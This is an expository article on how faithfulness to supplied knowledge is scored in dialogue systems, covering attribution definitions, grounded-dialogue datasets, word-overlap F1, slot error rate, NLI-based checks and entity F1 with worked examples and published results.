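# Scoring whether dialogue models use supplied knowledge faithfully, and the limits of overlap metrics

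## What faithful use of supplied knowledge means, and what a score can compare

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a natural language processing task, a system converses with a person and should base each reply on information supplied for that turn, such as a hotel's record, a few facts from a database, or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Language models tend to make fluent but unsupported statements, and a known source lets the reader check a reply. Developers also want to know how often a system keeps to its source across thousands of replies, which are too many to read. Many of the scores they use for this count the words or names that a reply shares with the source. The main difficulty is determining how far such a count can replace a judgement that the source supports the reply.

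*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) introduces BEGIN, a benchmark for testing such scores, and defines the task they apply to. At turn n, the system has a dialogue history H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁), which is everything the speakers have said so far, and knowledge K = (k₁, …, kⱼ). It must produce a response uₙ that is coherent with H and attributable to some non-empty part of K. A system can meet one requirement and fail the other. If it recites its paragraph whatever the user asks, its responses are attributable to K but not coherent with H. If it chats about a childhood it never had, its responses can fit the conversation but have no support in K.

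K takes three main forms. Systems that help a user book or find something usually work from slot-value pairs, which are named fields with their values. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example inform(NAME = pickwick hotel, PRICERANGE = moderate), which the system has to turn into a sentence. Other systems work from triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1963); a knowledge graph is a large store of these. Systems for open-ended conversation mostly work from plain text. The form affects scoring because an evaluator can use slot-value pairs to list everything the response ought to contain, whereas a passage comes with no such list and a good reply normally uses only a little of it.

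### Support and truth

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a test of support that an ordinary reader can apply. A sentence is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, [sentence]" at whatever level of confidence the evaluator has chosen.

The hearer has to interpret the sentence in its conversation first. In their example a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25. What the hearer checks is the full meaning, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The source has his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of release, November 1968. It does not have his age, so the hearer must subtract. Support therefore includes some inference. (The number 25 does occur in the source, but as a day in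 February. A program that matched words would give credit for it by accident.)

*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), a corrected dialogue dataset, uses a stricter definition. It calls uₙ faithful when uₙ is a semantic consequence of some non-empty subset Γ of K, meaning that no interpretation makes every member of Γ true and uₙ false. Read literally, this would exclude Harrison's age unless someone added the arithmetic to K. The human ratings, though, followed the procedure of Rashkin and colleagues, so the two definitions differ less in practice than their wording suggests.

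Neither definition requires K to be correct. If the Harrison passage had misprinted 1943 as 1934, the faithful answer would be 34, which is false. A response can also be true but unfaithful. Ji and colleagues give a passage that lists tennis's "Big Four" (Federer, Nadal, Djokovic and Murray) and a response saying that Djokovic has played among the world's top ten. This is true, but the response is unfaithful because the passage doesn't mention rankings.

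Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria side by side for question answering. They divide an answer into claims c and compare these with a reference text R:

- Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is hallucinated if R fails to support at least one claim (R ⊭ c).
- Under the factual-correctness criterion, it is hallucinated if R contradicts a claim (R ⊨ ¬c), or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue.

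The criteria give the same result for a correct answer alone, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer that contradicts R. They give different results for a correct answer with a true addition that R lacks. The Djokovic case is the same, with K in place of R. The factual criterion also depends on R being correct. If R contained the misprint, the criterion would reject 34 because it is untrue and 25 because it contradicts R.

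Researchers have used "hallucination" inconsistently for both of these senses. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucination from faithfulness hallucination. In grounded dialogue, the word usually means content that K does not support, even if it is true in the world. Ji and colleagues divide such content into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a response puts the Pickwick Hotel in a high price range. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as that the hotel is in San Diego.

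Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, call a claim a hallucination only if it is false relative to a stated "reference world", and they would mark a claim of unknown status as unknown. They also show that the verdict can depend on which world one picks. Suppose a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarization might call that answer a hallucination, while one in open-domain question answering might not.

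For a system instructed to answer from K alone, the strict usage seems right, so the system should not add a city, even the correct one. The case is weaker in casual conversation, where Ji and colleagues note that tolerance is higher because users also want to be engaged. Tests of newer language models keep the distinction too. FaithEval, which *aiXamine* (2025) includes in its suite of safety tests, has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. Some of the contexts are deliberately counterfactual, and on those the model gets credit for following the false premise.

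### Three datasets of grounded conversation

Much of the work on scoring text-grounded dialogue relies on three collections of conversations between crowdworkers. In each, a worker's reply serves as the reference response for a model at the same point in the conversation, so what the workers saw and were told to do affects every comparison.

*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) paired an "apprentice", who was curious about a topic, with a "wizard", who could read Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not see. These passages were the opening paragraphs of articles that a search system matched to the last two turns, plus the first ten sentences of the article on the topic. Before replying, the wizard clicked on one relevant sentence or on "no sentence used". Wizards were told not to parrot the sentence but to present it in a fun and engaging way. The dataset contains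 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics.

*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) introduces CMU-DoG, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia articles about 30 films. Each article was cut into four sections, one of basic information and three of key scenes, and workers received a new section every few turns. In 2,128 conversations, only one worker had the document and tried to persuade the other to watch the film or avoid it. In the other 1,984, both workers had the document, discussed its content and showed whether they liked the film. The persuaders were told not to use personal knowledge that was not in the document. But asking workers to show whether they liked the film practically invites remarks that no document could support.

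*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) assigned no roles. Each worker had a reading set about three entities, which contained Wikipedia introductions, "fun facts" from Reddit and, in three of the four set-ups, a Washington Post article. Partners had identical sets in some conversations and partly different ones in others. Workers marked the source they had used for each message, and could choose "Personal Knowledge". The collection has about 11,000 conversations.

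For BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues put the average length of K at 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in Topical-Chat. These figures depend on what counts as K. The 27 words are roughly the sentence the wizard clicked, but the wizard could read about 67 sentences on average, according to *Learning to Select Knowledge for Response Generation in Dialog Systems* (2019). A reply can therefore be based on a sentence that was on the wizard's screen and still lack support in K. For CMU-DoG, *A Compare Aggregate Transformer for Understanding Document-grounded Dialogue* (2020) uses the full document, about 800 words, instead of the current section. A single Topical-Chat article has 600 to 1,000 words, so a K of 271 words must leave out much of what most workers could read.

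### Kinds of response

Some ordinary replies fit neither "faithful" nor "unfaithful". *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) uses five labels. In an invented case that illustrates all five, a user asks whether Djokovic won Wimbledon in 2013, and K is the sentence "Andy Murray beat Novak Djokovic in the 2013 Wimbledon final".

- **Faithful** (they write "entailment"): K supports everything in the response. "No, he lost to Murray" qualifies.
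- **Hallucinated**: K does not support the content. This label also covers opinions, feelings and personal experiences. "I cried when he lost" would fall here, since K has nothing about anyone crying.
- **Partly hallucinated**: K supports some of the content and not the rest. "No, Murray beat him in straight sets" is true, but K does not give the score.
- **Generic**: the response conveys no information, as with "I'm not sure about that".
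- **Uncooperative**: K supports the response, but the response does not suit the conversation. If the user had asked "Do you play tennis yourself?", a recital of K would earn this label.

Only the last label depends on whether the reply suits H, so a score computed without H cannot detect it. BEGIN itself uses three labels: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. Its creators tried to divide unattributable replies into contradictions, unsupported additions and off-topic replies, but gave up because the boundaries were too hard to define and annotate. They kept the generic label because admitting ignorance is better than inventing something, and a score should not rate the two as equally bad.

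### Counting shared words

The simplest scores treat a text as a bag of words. Let m be the number of words that a response u shares with a target text T, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both. Then

precision = m / |u|

recall = m / |T|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m / (|u| + |T|)

where |u| and |T| are lengths in words. Precision is the share of the response that also occurs in the target, recall is the share of the target that the response reproduces, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. Take K above as the target, with its 10 words. "No, Murray beat him in straight sets" has 7 words, of which "Murray", "beat" and "in" occur in K. Precision is 3/7 = 0.43, recall is 3/10 = 0.30, and F1 is 6/17 = 0.35.

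Word counts ignore order and take no account of whether a response copies K or rewords it. A response that reuses the wording of K is extractive; one that puts the content in other words is abstractive. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a dataset of news summaries, introduced two measures of this that researchers on dialogue later borrowed. The procedure reads the response from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run, starting there, that also occurs in the source. It records that run as a fragment f and continues after it; if there is no match, it moves on by one word. Over all fragments,

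coverage = (1 / |u|) × Σ |f|

density = (1 / |u|) × Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the response's words that belong to a copied fragment. It is nearly the same as precision, except that a word repeated in the response can match the same source word twice. Density is the average length of the fragment each response word belongs to, counting zero for words in none. In the example Grusky and colleagues give, a 10-word summary contains fragments of 3 and 4 words, so its coverage is 7/10 = 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. Because density squares the fragment lengths, one long copied run counts for much more than the same words in scattered pieces.

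Here are five possible replies to the question about Djokovic, scored against K:

| Response | Label | F1 | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Murray beat Novak Djokovic in the 2013 Wimbledon final | faithful, extractive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| No, he lost to Murray | faithful, abstractive | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| No, Murray beat him in straight sets | partly hallucinated | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.7 |
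| Novak Djokovic beat Andy Murray in the 2013 Wimbledon final | hallucinated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.4 |
| I'm not sure about that | generic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The reply that reverses the result of the match has a perfect F1 score, while the most natural correct reply ranks fourth of five. Density separates the reversal from the verbatim copy, but it measures copying, and it also ranks the natural reply below the false one. These sentences were chosen to be difficult for the metrics, and they don't show how often real systems produce similar ones.

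The length of K affects F1 even when the response is equally faithful. If a 27-word response copies a sentence from the source and K is only that sentence, F1 is 1.00. If K is a 271-word Topical-Chat reading that contains the sentence, precision is still 1.00, but recall falls to 27/271 and F1 to 54/298, or 0.18.

### The reference response or the knowledge

The target T need not be K. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues scored their models by F1 against the reference response, as was usual in dialogue research. Knowledge F1 instead uses the human speaker's knowledge text as the target. Dziri and colleagues report both kinds of score for FaithDial and label each with the pair of texts it compares.

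The two comparisons measure different things and can conflict. Suppose the human at that point in the dataset had written "No, and I was heartbroken for him". The model response "No, and I was gutted for him" shares six of its seven words with that reference and gets an F1 of 0.86, although it shares no words with K and expresses a feeling that K does not support. The faithful response "No, he lost to Murray" gets 0.17 against the same reference.

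A high score against the reference means that the model's reply resembled one person's, and that person may have been speaking from memory or making conversation. Human replies in these datasets often go beyond K. Ji and colleagues add that the same input allows many good replies, and that no dataset can list them all. Dziri and colleagues left the reference out of BEGIN entirely because it might itself be unattributable.

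One advantage of the reference is that a person wrote it in answer to that user, so resemblance to it is some evidence that a response fits the conversation. Comparison with K alone gives no such evidence, because a verbatim copy of K scores 1.00 whatever the user asked. A metric can use both texts, and Ji and colleagues describe one called PARENT that does so for descriptions generated from tables.

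### Entailment

A score can also compare meanings instead of counting words. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it undetermined (neutral). A faithfulness score can take K as the premise and the response as the hypothesis, and use the probability that a trained classifier assigns to entailment. In principle this handles the worst rows of the table, since K entails that Djokovic lost to Murray and contradicts the reversed result, however many words the texts share.

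NLI labels do not match faithfulness exactly. Ji and colleagues give the premise "Putin is president" and the hypothesis "Putin is U.S. president". By the conventions of NLI data, an annotator could label the pair neutral or even entailed, yet "U.S." would count as a hallucination because the premise does not support it. A single label for a whole sentence also does not show which part is unsupported. For example, "No, Murray beat him in straight sets" is labeled neutral, though half of it is supported. Dialogue adds the problem that Rashkin and colleagues encountered with Harrison's age. A classifier that receives only K and the words "No, he lost to Murray" cannot identify "he". It also needs the user's question, or a version of the response with the name filled in.

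## Slot error rate in a restaurant and hotel information system

When K is a list of slot-value pairs, a program can check each pair. In *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015), Wen, Gašić and colleagues used such a list to score a neural generator that told people about restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. Their measure, the slot error rate (ERR), counts the slots that a sentence leaves out or adds. Researchers still use versions of it.

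### Dialogue acts and delexicalisation

In a system of this kind, a dialogue manager decides what to tell the user and a generator puts it into words. The manager's decision takes the form of a dialogue act, which is an act type (inform, confirm, reject and so on) followed by slots with their values. One act in the restaurant data was

inform(name = red door cafe, goodformeal = breakfast, area = cathedral hill, kidsallowed = no)

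and the generator turned it into several sentences, one of them ending "and does not allow children". Each domain had eight act types and 12 slots. To collect training data, Wen and colleagues showed crowdworkers dialogues from an earlier trial, turn by turn, and asked them to write the system's reply for each act. This gave about 5,000 replies per domain.

Before training, a program replaced the values in these replies with the names of their slots, a step called delexicalisation, so that "Red Door Cafe is in Cathedral Hill" became "NAME is in AREA". The generator learns to write sentences with these placeholders, and a program puts the values back afterwards. One sentence pattern can then serve for every restaurant, which matters when there are only 5,000 examples. The generator also can't get a phone number wrong, because it never writes one. It can still leave out a placeholder or insert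 one that doesn't belong.

The generator was an LSTM, a neural network that writes one word at a time and carries a memory of what came before. Wen and colleagues gave it an extra vector d, with entries for the act type and for each slot-value pair. At each word the network multiplied d by a gate r, whose entries lie between 0 and 1:

dₜ = rₜ ⊙ dₜ₋₁

The gate learned to shrink a slot's entry in d once words for that slot had appeared, so d roughly listed what was left to say. Training penalised whatever remained in d at the end of the sentence.

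### What the formula counts

For an act with N slots,

ERR = (p + q) / N

where p is the number of missing slots and q the number of redundant ones. A program finds both by matching placeholders exactly. Here are some invented responses to the act inform(name, food, pricerange), which has N = 3:

| Response before the values go back in | p | q | ERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAME serves FOOD food in the PRICERANGE price range | 0 | 0 | 0 |
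| NAME serves FOOD food and has free parking | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| NAME serves FOOD food in the AREA area | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| NAME serves PRICERANGE FOOD food and has free parking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NAME is PRICERANGE but does not serve FOOD food | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ERR correctly counts the missing price in the second row but not the free parking, because parking has no placeholder. The fourth row includes the price, so it gets a perfect score of 0 despite containing an invented fact. So q covers only hallucinations that use a slot the system already has. The last row also scores 0, even though it contradicts the act.

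Yes/no slots cause a different problem. Suppose the act contains kids-allowed = no and the response says that the restaurant "welcomes children". Exact matching cannot distinguish this from a correct response such as "does not allow children", because neither contains the word "no". If the program counts the slot as missing, it penalises the correct response, and if it skips the slot, it misses the error. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that it also applies to slots with the value "don't care". One of their hotel acts had dogsallowed = dontcare, and a good realisation was "there are 182 hotels if you do not care whether dogs are allowed".

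Slot error rate also doesn't measure whether a sentence conveys the right act type. In the paper's samples, the act informonly tells the user that a certain hotel is the only one that fits. Four of the five sentences shown for this act include the word "only". The other says that the hotel "has internet and near haight, it does accept credit cards", which doesn't tell the user that there is no alternative.

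ERR also doesn't measure whether each value is assigned to the right item. *Semantic Refinement GRU-based Neural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Tran and Nguyen, 2017) discusses dialogue acts that compare two products. If laptop A is light and cheap and laptop B is heavy and expensive, a generator may write that A is light and heavy while B is cheap and expensive. Every slot appears exactly once, so ERR is 0.

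### The 2015 results

Wen and colleagues compared their generator with eight others, including versions of their own. They reported slot error rate (ERR) alongside BLEU, which measures how many of a response's one- to four-word sequences also appear in human replies to the same dialogue act.

| System | BLEU, restaurants | ERR (%), restaurants | BLEU, hotels | ERR (%), hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
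| Handwritten rules | 0.451 | 0.0 | 0.560 | 0.0 |
| Human reply to the most similar act | 0.602 | 0.87 | 0.676 | 1.87 |
| Class-based language model | 0.627 | 8.70 | 0.734 | 5.35 |
| Simple recurrent network, no gate | 0.706 | 4.15 | 0.813 | 3.14 |
| LSTM, no gate | 0.714 | 1.79 | 0.817 | 1.93 |
| Simple recurrent network, rule-based gate | 0.710 | 1.52 | 0.815 | 1.74 |
| LSTM, rule-based gate | 0.717 | 0.63 | 0.818 | 1.53 |
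| LSTM, learned gate | 0.711 | 0.62 | 0.802 | 0.78 |
| LSTM, learned gate, two layers | 0.731 | 0.46 | 0.832 | 0.41 |

The handwritten rules made no slot errors but had the lowest BLEU, because their stock sentences were unlike what the crowdworkers wrote. Resemblance to human replies and coverage of the slots are therefore different properties. The LSTM results also support this, since a rule-based gate cut ERR from 1.79% to 0.63% in the restaurant domain but hardly changed BLEU.

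The figures for the best system look very good. Restaurant acts had 2.25 slots on average, so an ERR of 0.46% means roughly one slot error per hundred responses. But ERR was also part of the procedure that chose those responses. For each act the generator sampled 20 candidates, and the system kept the five with the highest score

R = −(F_f + F_b + λ·ERR)

where F_f is the generator's own cost for the sentence, F_b is the cost from a second network trained on the sentences in reverse order, and λ is a constant. Wen and colleagues set λ to a large value so as to penalise bad candidates severely.

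Suppose each of a generator's 20 candidates has a 50% chance of containing a slot error, independently of the others. At least five will be free of errors 99.4% of the time, and a large enough λ ensures that the system selects them. The reported ERR would then be close to 0, even though half of the generator's sentences contain errors. Filtering is fine in a working system, because users only hear the sentences that pass the filter. But the low ERR isn't independent evidence of faithfulness, and the filter doesn't catch claims about free parking or children being welcome, because ERR does not count them.

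The human ratings are more independent evidence about ERR. Crowdworkers rated about 1,300 restaurant responses from each of four systems, on a scale up to 3. For informativeness, the two-layer LSTM scored 2.58, the single-layer one 2.59, the simple network with a rule-based gate 2.53 and the class-based model 2.46, which is close to the order by ERR. The raters also preferred the two-layer system to the class-based model 62.3% of the time. However, Wen and colleagues defined informativeness as whether the response contains all the information in the act, so a response that did this but also invented a car park would deserve full marks. The ratings therefore support ERR as a measure of omissions, but provide little evidence about how well it measures additions.

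The exact numbers also depend on the set-up. Tran and Nguyen used the same formula, with λ = 1,000, and retrained the single-layer LSTM from the published code. They measured an ERR of 3.07% on hotels, up from 0.78% in the original results, and 0.38% on restaurants, down from 0.62%. They reported the run with the best validation BLEU out of five, while Wen and colleagues averaged over five runs. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between systems from different papers probably don't mean much.

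### Pattern-matching scripts for the E2E data

Placeholders work less well when people put values in their own words. The E2E dataset has roughly 51,000 crowdsourced sentences about restaurants, and its writers turned "less than £20" into "cheap" and a low customer rating into "one-star". To score systems trained on such data, researchers write scripts with a list of search patterns for each value.

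Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, built a script of this kind and used a slightly different formula:

slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong values) / slots

The formula needs a separate term for wrong values here because a person or model writing out the full text can get a value wrong. In one example, a seven-slot record lists a coffee shop called Cotto as by the riverside. The sentence gives its location as the city centre and omits the price. With one wrong value and one missing slot, the slot error rate is 2/7, or about 0.29.

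That sentence is one of the dataset's reference responses, written by a crowdworker. By the script's count, the human-written sentences in the training set had a slot error rate of 17.69%. Dušek and colleagues therefore kept the sentences and corrected the records to match them, then trained the same generators on the original and the cleaned data. On the original test set, the error rate of TGen, a standard system for this task, fell from 4.27% with the original training data to 0.12% with the cleaned data. Its BLEU score barely changed, going from 66.41 to 66.24 on a scale of 100, so BLEU alone would not have shown the improvement.

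The LSTM of Wen and colleagues did badly in this test, with an error rate of 31.51% on the original data and 29.37% after cleaning. Dušek and colleagues suspect this is mainly because the system relies so heavily on delexicalisation.

Pattern-matching scripts also make mistakes. When Dušek and colleagues checked 200 of the cleaned human sentences by hand, they found that the script had misread something in 39. In 400 sentences from TGen it made only two mistakes, because neural generators of the time stuck to common phrases. A script tuned on such output would probably do worse on a current language model, whose wording varies more.

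Almost all the errors were omissions. Of TGen's 4.27% error rate, missing slots made up 4.11 points and added slots 0.14. The script could detect an added slot only if it belonged to one of the eight E2E attributes, so its count alone is weak evidence that the system rarely invented things. But Dušek and colleagues also annotated 100 of TGen's outputs by hand and found 22 missing slots, no added slots and no wrong values.

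### Checking slots by entailment

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, replaced the patterns with a general NLI model that they did not train any further. A template turns each slot into a short sentence, and the model then checks entailment in both directions:

1. For omissions, the response is the premise and each fact in turn is the hypothesis. If the response does not entail a fact, the fact is missing.
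2. For hallucinations, all the facts together are the premise and the response is the hypothesis. If the facts do not entail the response, it contains something extra.

In their example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and is in the riverside area. The response is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area". The model gives a probability of 0.97 that the response entails the location and 0.04 that it entails that Blue Spice is a pub, so the second fact is counted as missing. It gives a probability of 0.11 that the facts entail the response, because none of them is about kids. This check in the other direction isn't limited to a list of slots, so it can in principle catch an unsupported claim about free parking.

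On 13,230 system outputs from the E2E challenge, the NLI check and the slot script agreed 93.3% of the time on whether an output was correct. Dušek and Kasner reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged the NLI check right in 45 and the script right in 34. The script had no pattern for "for all the family", so it reported family-friendly = yes as missing. It also failed to catch "with full service", which the NLI check flagged because it was not in the data. The NLI check did not accept "adult only" as a wording of family-friendly = no. Most E2E writers treat the two as equivalent, but a place can be unsuitable for families and still admit children.

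Judged against expert annotations, the script was more accurate than the NLI check. It was right on 99.5% of 400 system outputs, compared with 97.8% for the NLI check, and on 88.5% of 200 human-written sentences, compared with 70.0%. Handwritten patterns can therefore still work better for a single small domain, but the NLI check needs much less preparation and carries over to other data. On WebNLG, a dataset of knowledge-graph triples from many domains, the NLI check's confidence correlated with human ratings at about 0.63, close to the 0.59 for BLEU and below the 0.73 for METEOR, another overlap metric. Unlike BLEU and METEOR, the NLI check does not need human reference texts.

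### Slot scores for language models

Slot counts are still used. Vázquez and Torres (2026), in *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on four dialogue datasets and reported Slot Accuracy, the share of input values that appear in the output. This measure drops q from the formula. One output about the video game *Tony Hawk's Pro Skater 3* gives the correct rating, T for Teen, then adds that the game "is rated t (for physical)", and still scores 1.00. Another, about the game *Crysis*, omits the age rating and the multiplayer mode, two of its six slots, and scores 0.80. Four slots out of six would give 0.67, so the program probably skipped the yes/no slot for multiplayer and counted four out of five. If so, the limit that Wen and colleagues described in 2015 still applies.

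In *LatticeBridge*, Alpay and Kilictas (2026) tested a decoding method that steers a small model towards including required phrases. On E2E, it included all of them in 47.3% of cases, compared with 39.1% for picking the best of 16 samples. They count unsupported values separately, as "source intrusion", because an output can contain every required value and also one that the record does not support. They draw the list of possible unsupported values from the other records in the data, so the count would miss a new kind of fact.

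Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, go further and train a language model to label each fact as correct, incorrect, omitted or extra. For an extra fact, the model has to write out the unsupported triple itself. The labels then give

precision = correct / (correct + extra + incorrect)

recall = correct / (correct + omitted + incorrect)

In one example, the data has five triples about Marie Curie. The text gets three right, puts her birth in Krakow instead of Warsaw, omits the year of her death, and adds her move to Paris and her husband Pierre. Precision is 3/6 = 0.50 and recall is 3/5 = 0.60. Dušek and colleagues' formula would give (2 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.80, which does not show whether the text omitted facts or added ones that were not in the data.

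Extra facts were the hardest to find. On WebNLG texts with artificial errors, prompted GPT-5.1 reached an F1 of 81.7% for omitted facts, 78.1% for incorrect ones and 18.0% for extra ones. The best fine-tuned model for extra facts reached 82.2%. Part of GPT-5.1's low score may come from the matching, since a model can notice an addition but write the triple differently from the answer key. Even so, additions are harder to look for than omissions because they don't correspond to anything in the input.

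A language model can also judge the whole text at once. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had nine open-weight models turn triples, some of them counterfactual, into sentences and used another model, Kimi K3, to rate the results from 1 to 5. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is historically correct but unfaithful to the input. A slot script would easily catch this error because 2013 is missing from the output.

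For the two largest models in the study, Kimi K3 found missing facts in 0.3% to 0.5% of outputs and unsupported information in 0.6% to 0.7%. Omissions were thus no longer the main problem, whereas they had been for TGen, although the data and the counting method differ. If this holds more widely, slot accuracy now measures the less frequent kind of error. In a small human evaluation in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), the two kinds of error were about equally common. Of 100 WebNLG outputs from Llama 3.3, five had major hallucinations and six had omissions. A rule-based program written by GPT-4.1 also had six omissions but no hallucinations, which recalls the perfect ERR of the handwritten rules in 2015.

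### From closed sets of values to open text

ERR works when the dialogue manager has already specified what the response must contain, so that N is known and anything missing is an error. Each value must also have only a few recognisable wordings, as a name, a postcode or a price range does. The count then takes little work and is easy to check, and on repetitive system output it agrees almost perfectly with expert judgement.

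Slot error rate depends on a known number of required slots, N, and on fixed wording that a program can match. A passage of text provides neither. A good reply uses only a little of the passage, so there is no N to count against. Dušek and Kasner note a similar limit of their own method: if the generator chooses which facts to mention and nobody has recorded the choice, only the check for hallucinations applies. The remaining task is to detect additions, which slot counts have always done worst. Names of people, places and films are still easy to recognise in open text, and entity F1 makes use of this, but most of the information about them has no fixed wording.

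## Entity F1, from an in-car assistant to knowledge-graph triples

Entity F1 compares the names and values in a response, such as people, places, times and addresses, with a target set of entities, and ignores all other words. Because it does not need a list of slots that the response must express, researchers can use it for systems that have no dialogue manager and generate a reply directly from the conversation and a database. Researchers take the target set from the reference response when they evaluate booking and information systems, and some take it from the supplied knowledge when they evaluate open-ended conversation.

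### An assistant for drivers

*Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Eric, Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) tested an in-car assistant using a target taken from the reference response. The team collected 3,031 dialogues about calendar appointments, weather forecasts and navigation. One crowdworker played the driver, with a goal such as finding out how warm San Mateo would be over the next two days. Another played the car and wrote its replies using a private table of six or seven rows. The neural model trained on these dialogues stored each table cell as a triple, such as (dinner, time, 8pm). At each step it wrote either an ordinary word or a placeholder for a table value, which a program then looked up.

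The scoring has four steps:

1. Take the entities in the crowdworker's reply as the gold set G for that turn.
2. Put them in canonical form, so that different wordings of the same value match. The string "20 Main Street", for example, becomes "Pizza My Heart address".
3. Find the canonical entities in the system's reply, which gives a set E.
4. Add up the counts over all the responses in the test data and calculate a single score from the totals, which is called micro-averaging.

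In symbols, with i running over the responses,

precision = Σ |Eᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / Σ |Eᵢ|

recall = Σ |Eᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / Σ |Gᵢ|

F1 = 2 Σ |Eᵢ ∩ Gᵢ| / (Σ |Eᵢ| + Σ |Gᵢ|)

The table gives the results as percentages, with the average rating for correctness that crowdworkers gave to three of the systems.

| System | Entity F1, all | Calendar | Weather | Navigation | Correctness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 43.8 | 61.3 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 3.96 |
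| Plain neural model, no table | 30.0 | 30.0 | 42.4 | 17.9 | – |
| Copy Net | 37.0 | 28.1 | 50.1 | 28.4 | 3.52 |
| Key-value model | 48.0 | 62.9 | 47.0 | 41.3 | 3.70 |
| Second group of people | 60.7 | 64.3 | 61.6 | 55.2 | – |

The key-value model had the highest entity F1. But when crowdworkers rated responses from 80 test dialogues, they found those from the handwritten rules the most correct, although the rules scored 4.2 points lower on entity F1. Eric and colleagues put more weight on a separate test with live chats, where the key-value model did best. In that test, people rated fluency, cooperativeness and humanlikeness, but not correctness.

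For the last row, a second group of crowdworkers replied to the same turns, with the first group's replies as the target. The second group scored only 60.7, which Eric and colleagues treat as an upper limit for models. If most of these replies were correct, a system could lose nearly 40 points just by mentioning different entities from the first group.

### High scores without the forecast

Copy Net scored highest on weather questions, with 50.1. It relies only on the dialogue history and looks up nothing in the forecast. The key-value model, which does use the forecast, scored 47.0.

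Suppose a driver asks "Will it rain in Fresno on Tuesday?", and the crowdworker, after checking the table, answers "No, it won't rain in Fresno on Tuesday". A system that cannot see the table answers "Yes, it will rain in Fresno on Tuesday". Both replies contain the entities *rain*, *Fresno* and *Tuesday*, which were all in the driver's question, so the false reply gets an F1 of 1.0. Questions like this are common in the data. *Towards Large-Scale Interpretable Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Dialogue Systems* (2022) sorts turns from the in-car dialogues by the kind of reasoning they need, and puts 543 of 1,032 weather turns in a true-or-false class.

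Wen, Liu and colleagues (2018), not the group that introduced slot error rate, later found the same pattern in *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Task-oriented Dialogue with Dialogue State Representation*. They trained a plain neural model with no table lookup, which scored 53.5 on weather, against 56.3 for their own system, which consults the table. They note that an entity in the question, such as the location, is likely to reappear in the answer. In navigation, where the driver usually does not know the address yet, the plain model scored 17.5 and theirs 56.9. Entity F1 is therefore better evidence of table use when the answer contains values the user has not mentioned.

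In *Multi-Grained Knowledge Retrieval for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested the same response generator with different sets of seven database records on MultiWOZ, a dataset of conversations about restaurants, hotels and attractions. Entity F1 was 51.45 with the records prepared for each dialogue. It fell to 45.56 with records from an ordinary keyword search, which included the right place only 26.32% of the time. The drop of only about six points suggests that much of the score did not depend on having the right records.

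### Correct replies that count as errors

A reply can also use the table correctly and still get a low score. Wen and colleagues print a navigation table with two coffee shops, both one mile away: Cafe Venetia at 269 Alger Dr and Teavana at 145 Amherst St. Suppose the driver asks for the nearest coffee, and the reference response is "Cafe Venetia is 1 mile away at 269 Alger Dr". Here are four possible replies:

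| Response | Supported by the table | Entity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cafe Venetia is 1 mile away at 269 Alger Dr | yes | 1.00 |
| Cafe Venetia is 1 mile away at 145 Amherst St | no | 0.67 |
| Teavana is 1 mile away at 145 Amherst St | yes | 0.33 |
| There are two within a mile. Do you want to avoid the road block? | yes | 0.00 |

The second reply would send the driver to the wrong address but scores twice as high as the third, which is as good an answer as the reference. The fourth may be the most helpful, because there is a car collision near Cafe Venetia and a road block near Teavana, but it shares no entity with the reference, so it scores 0.

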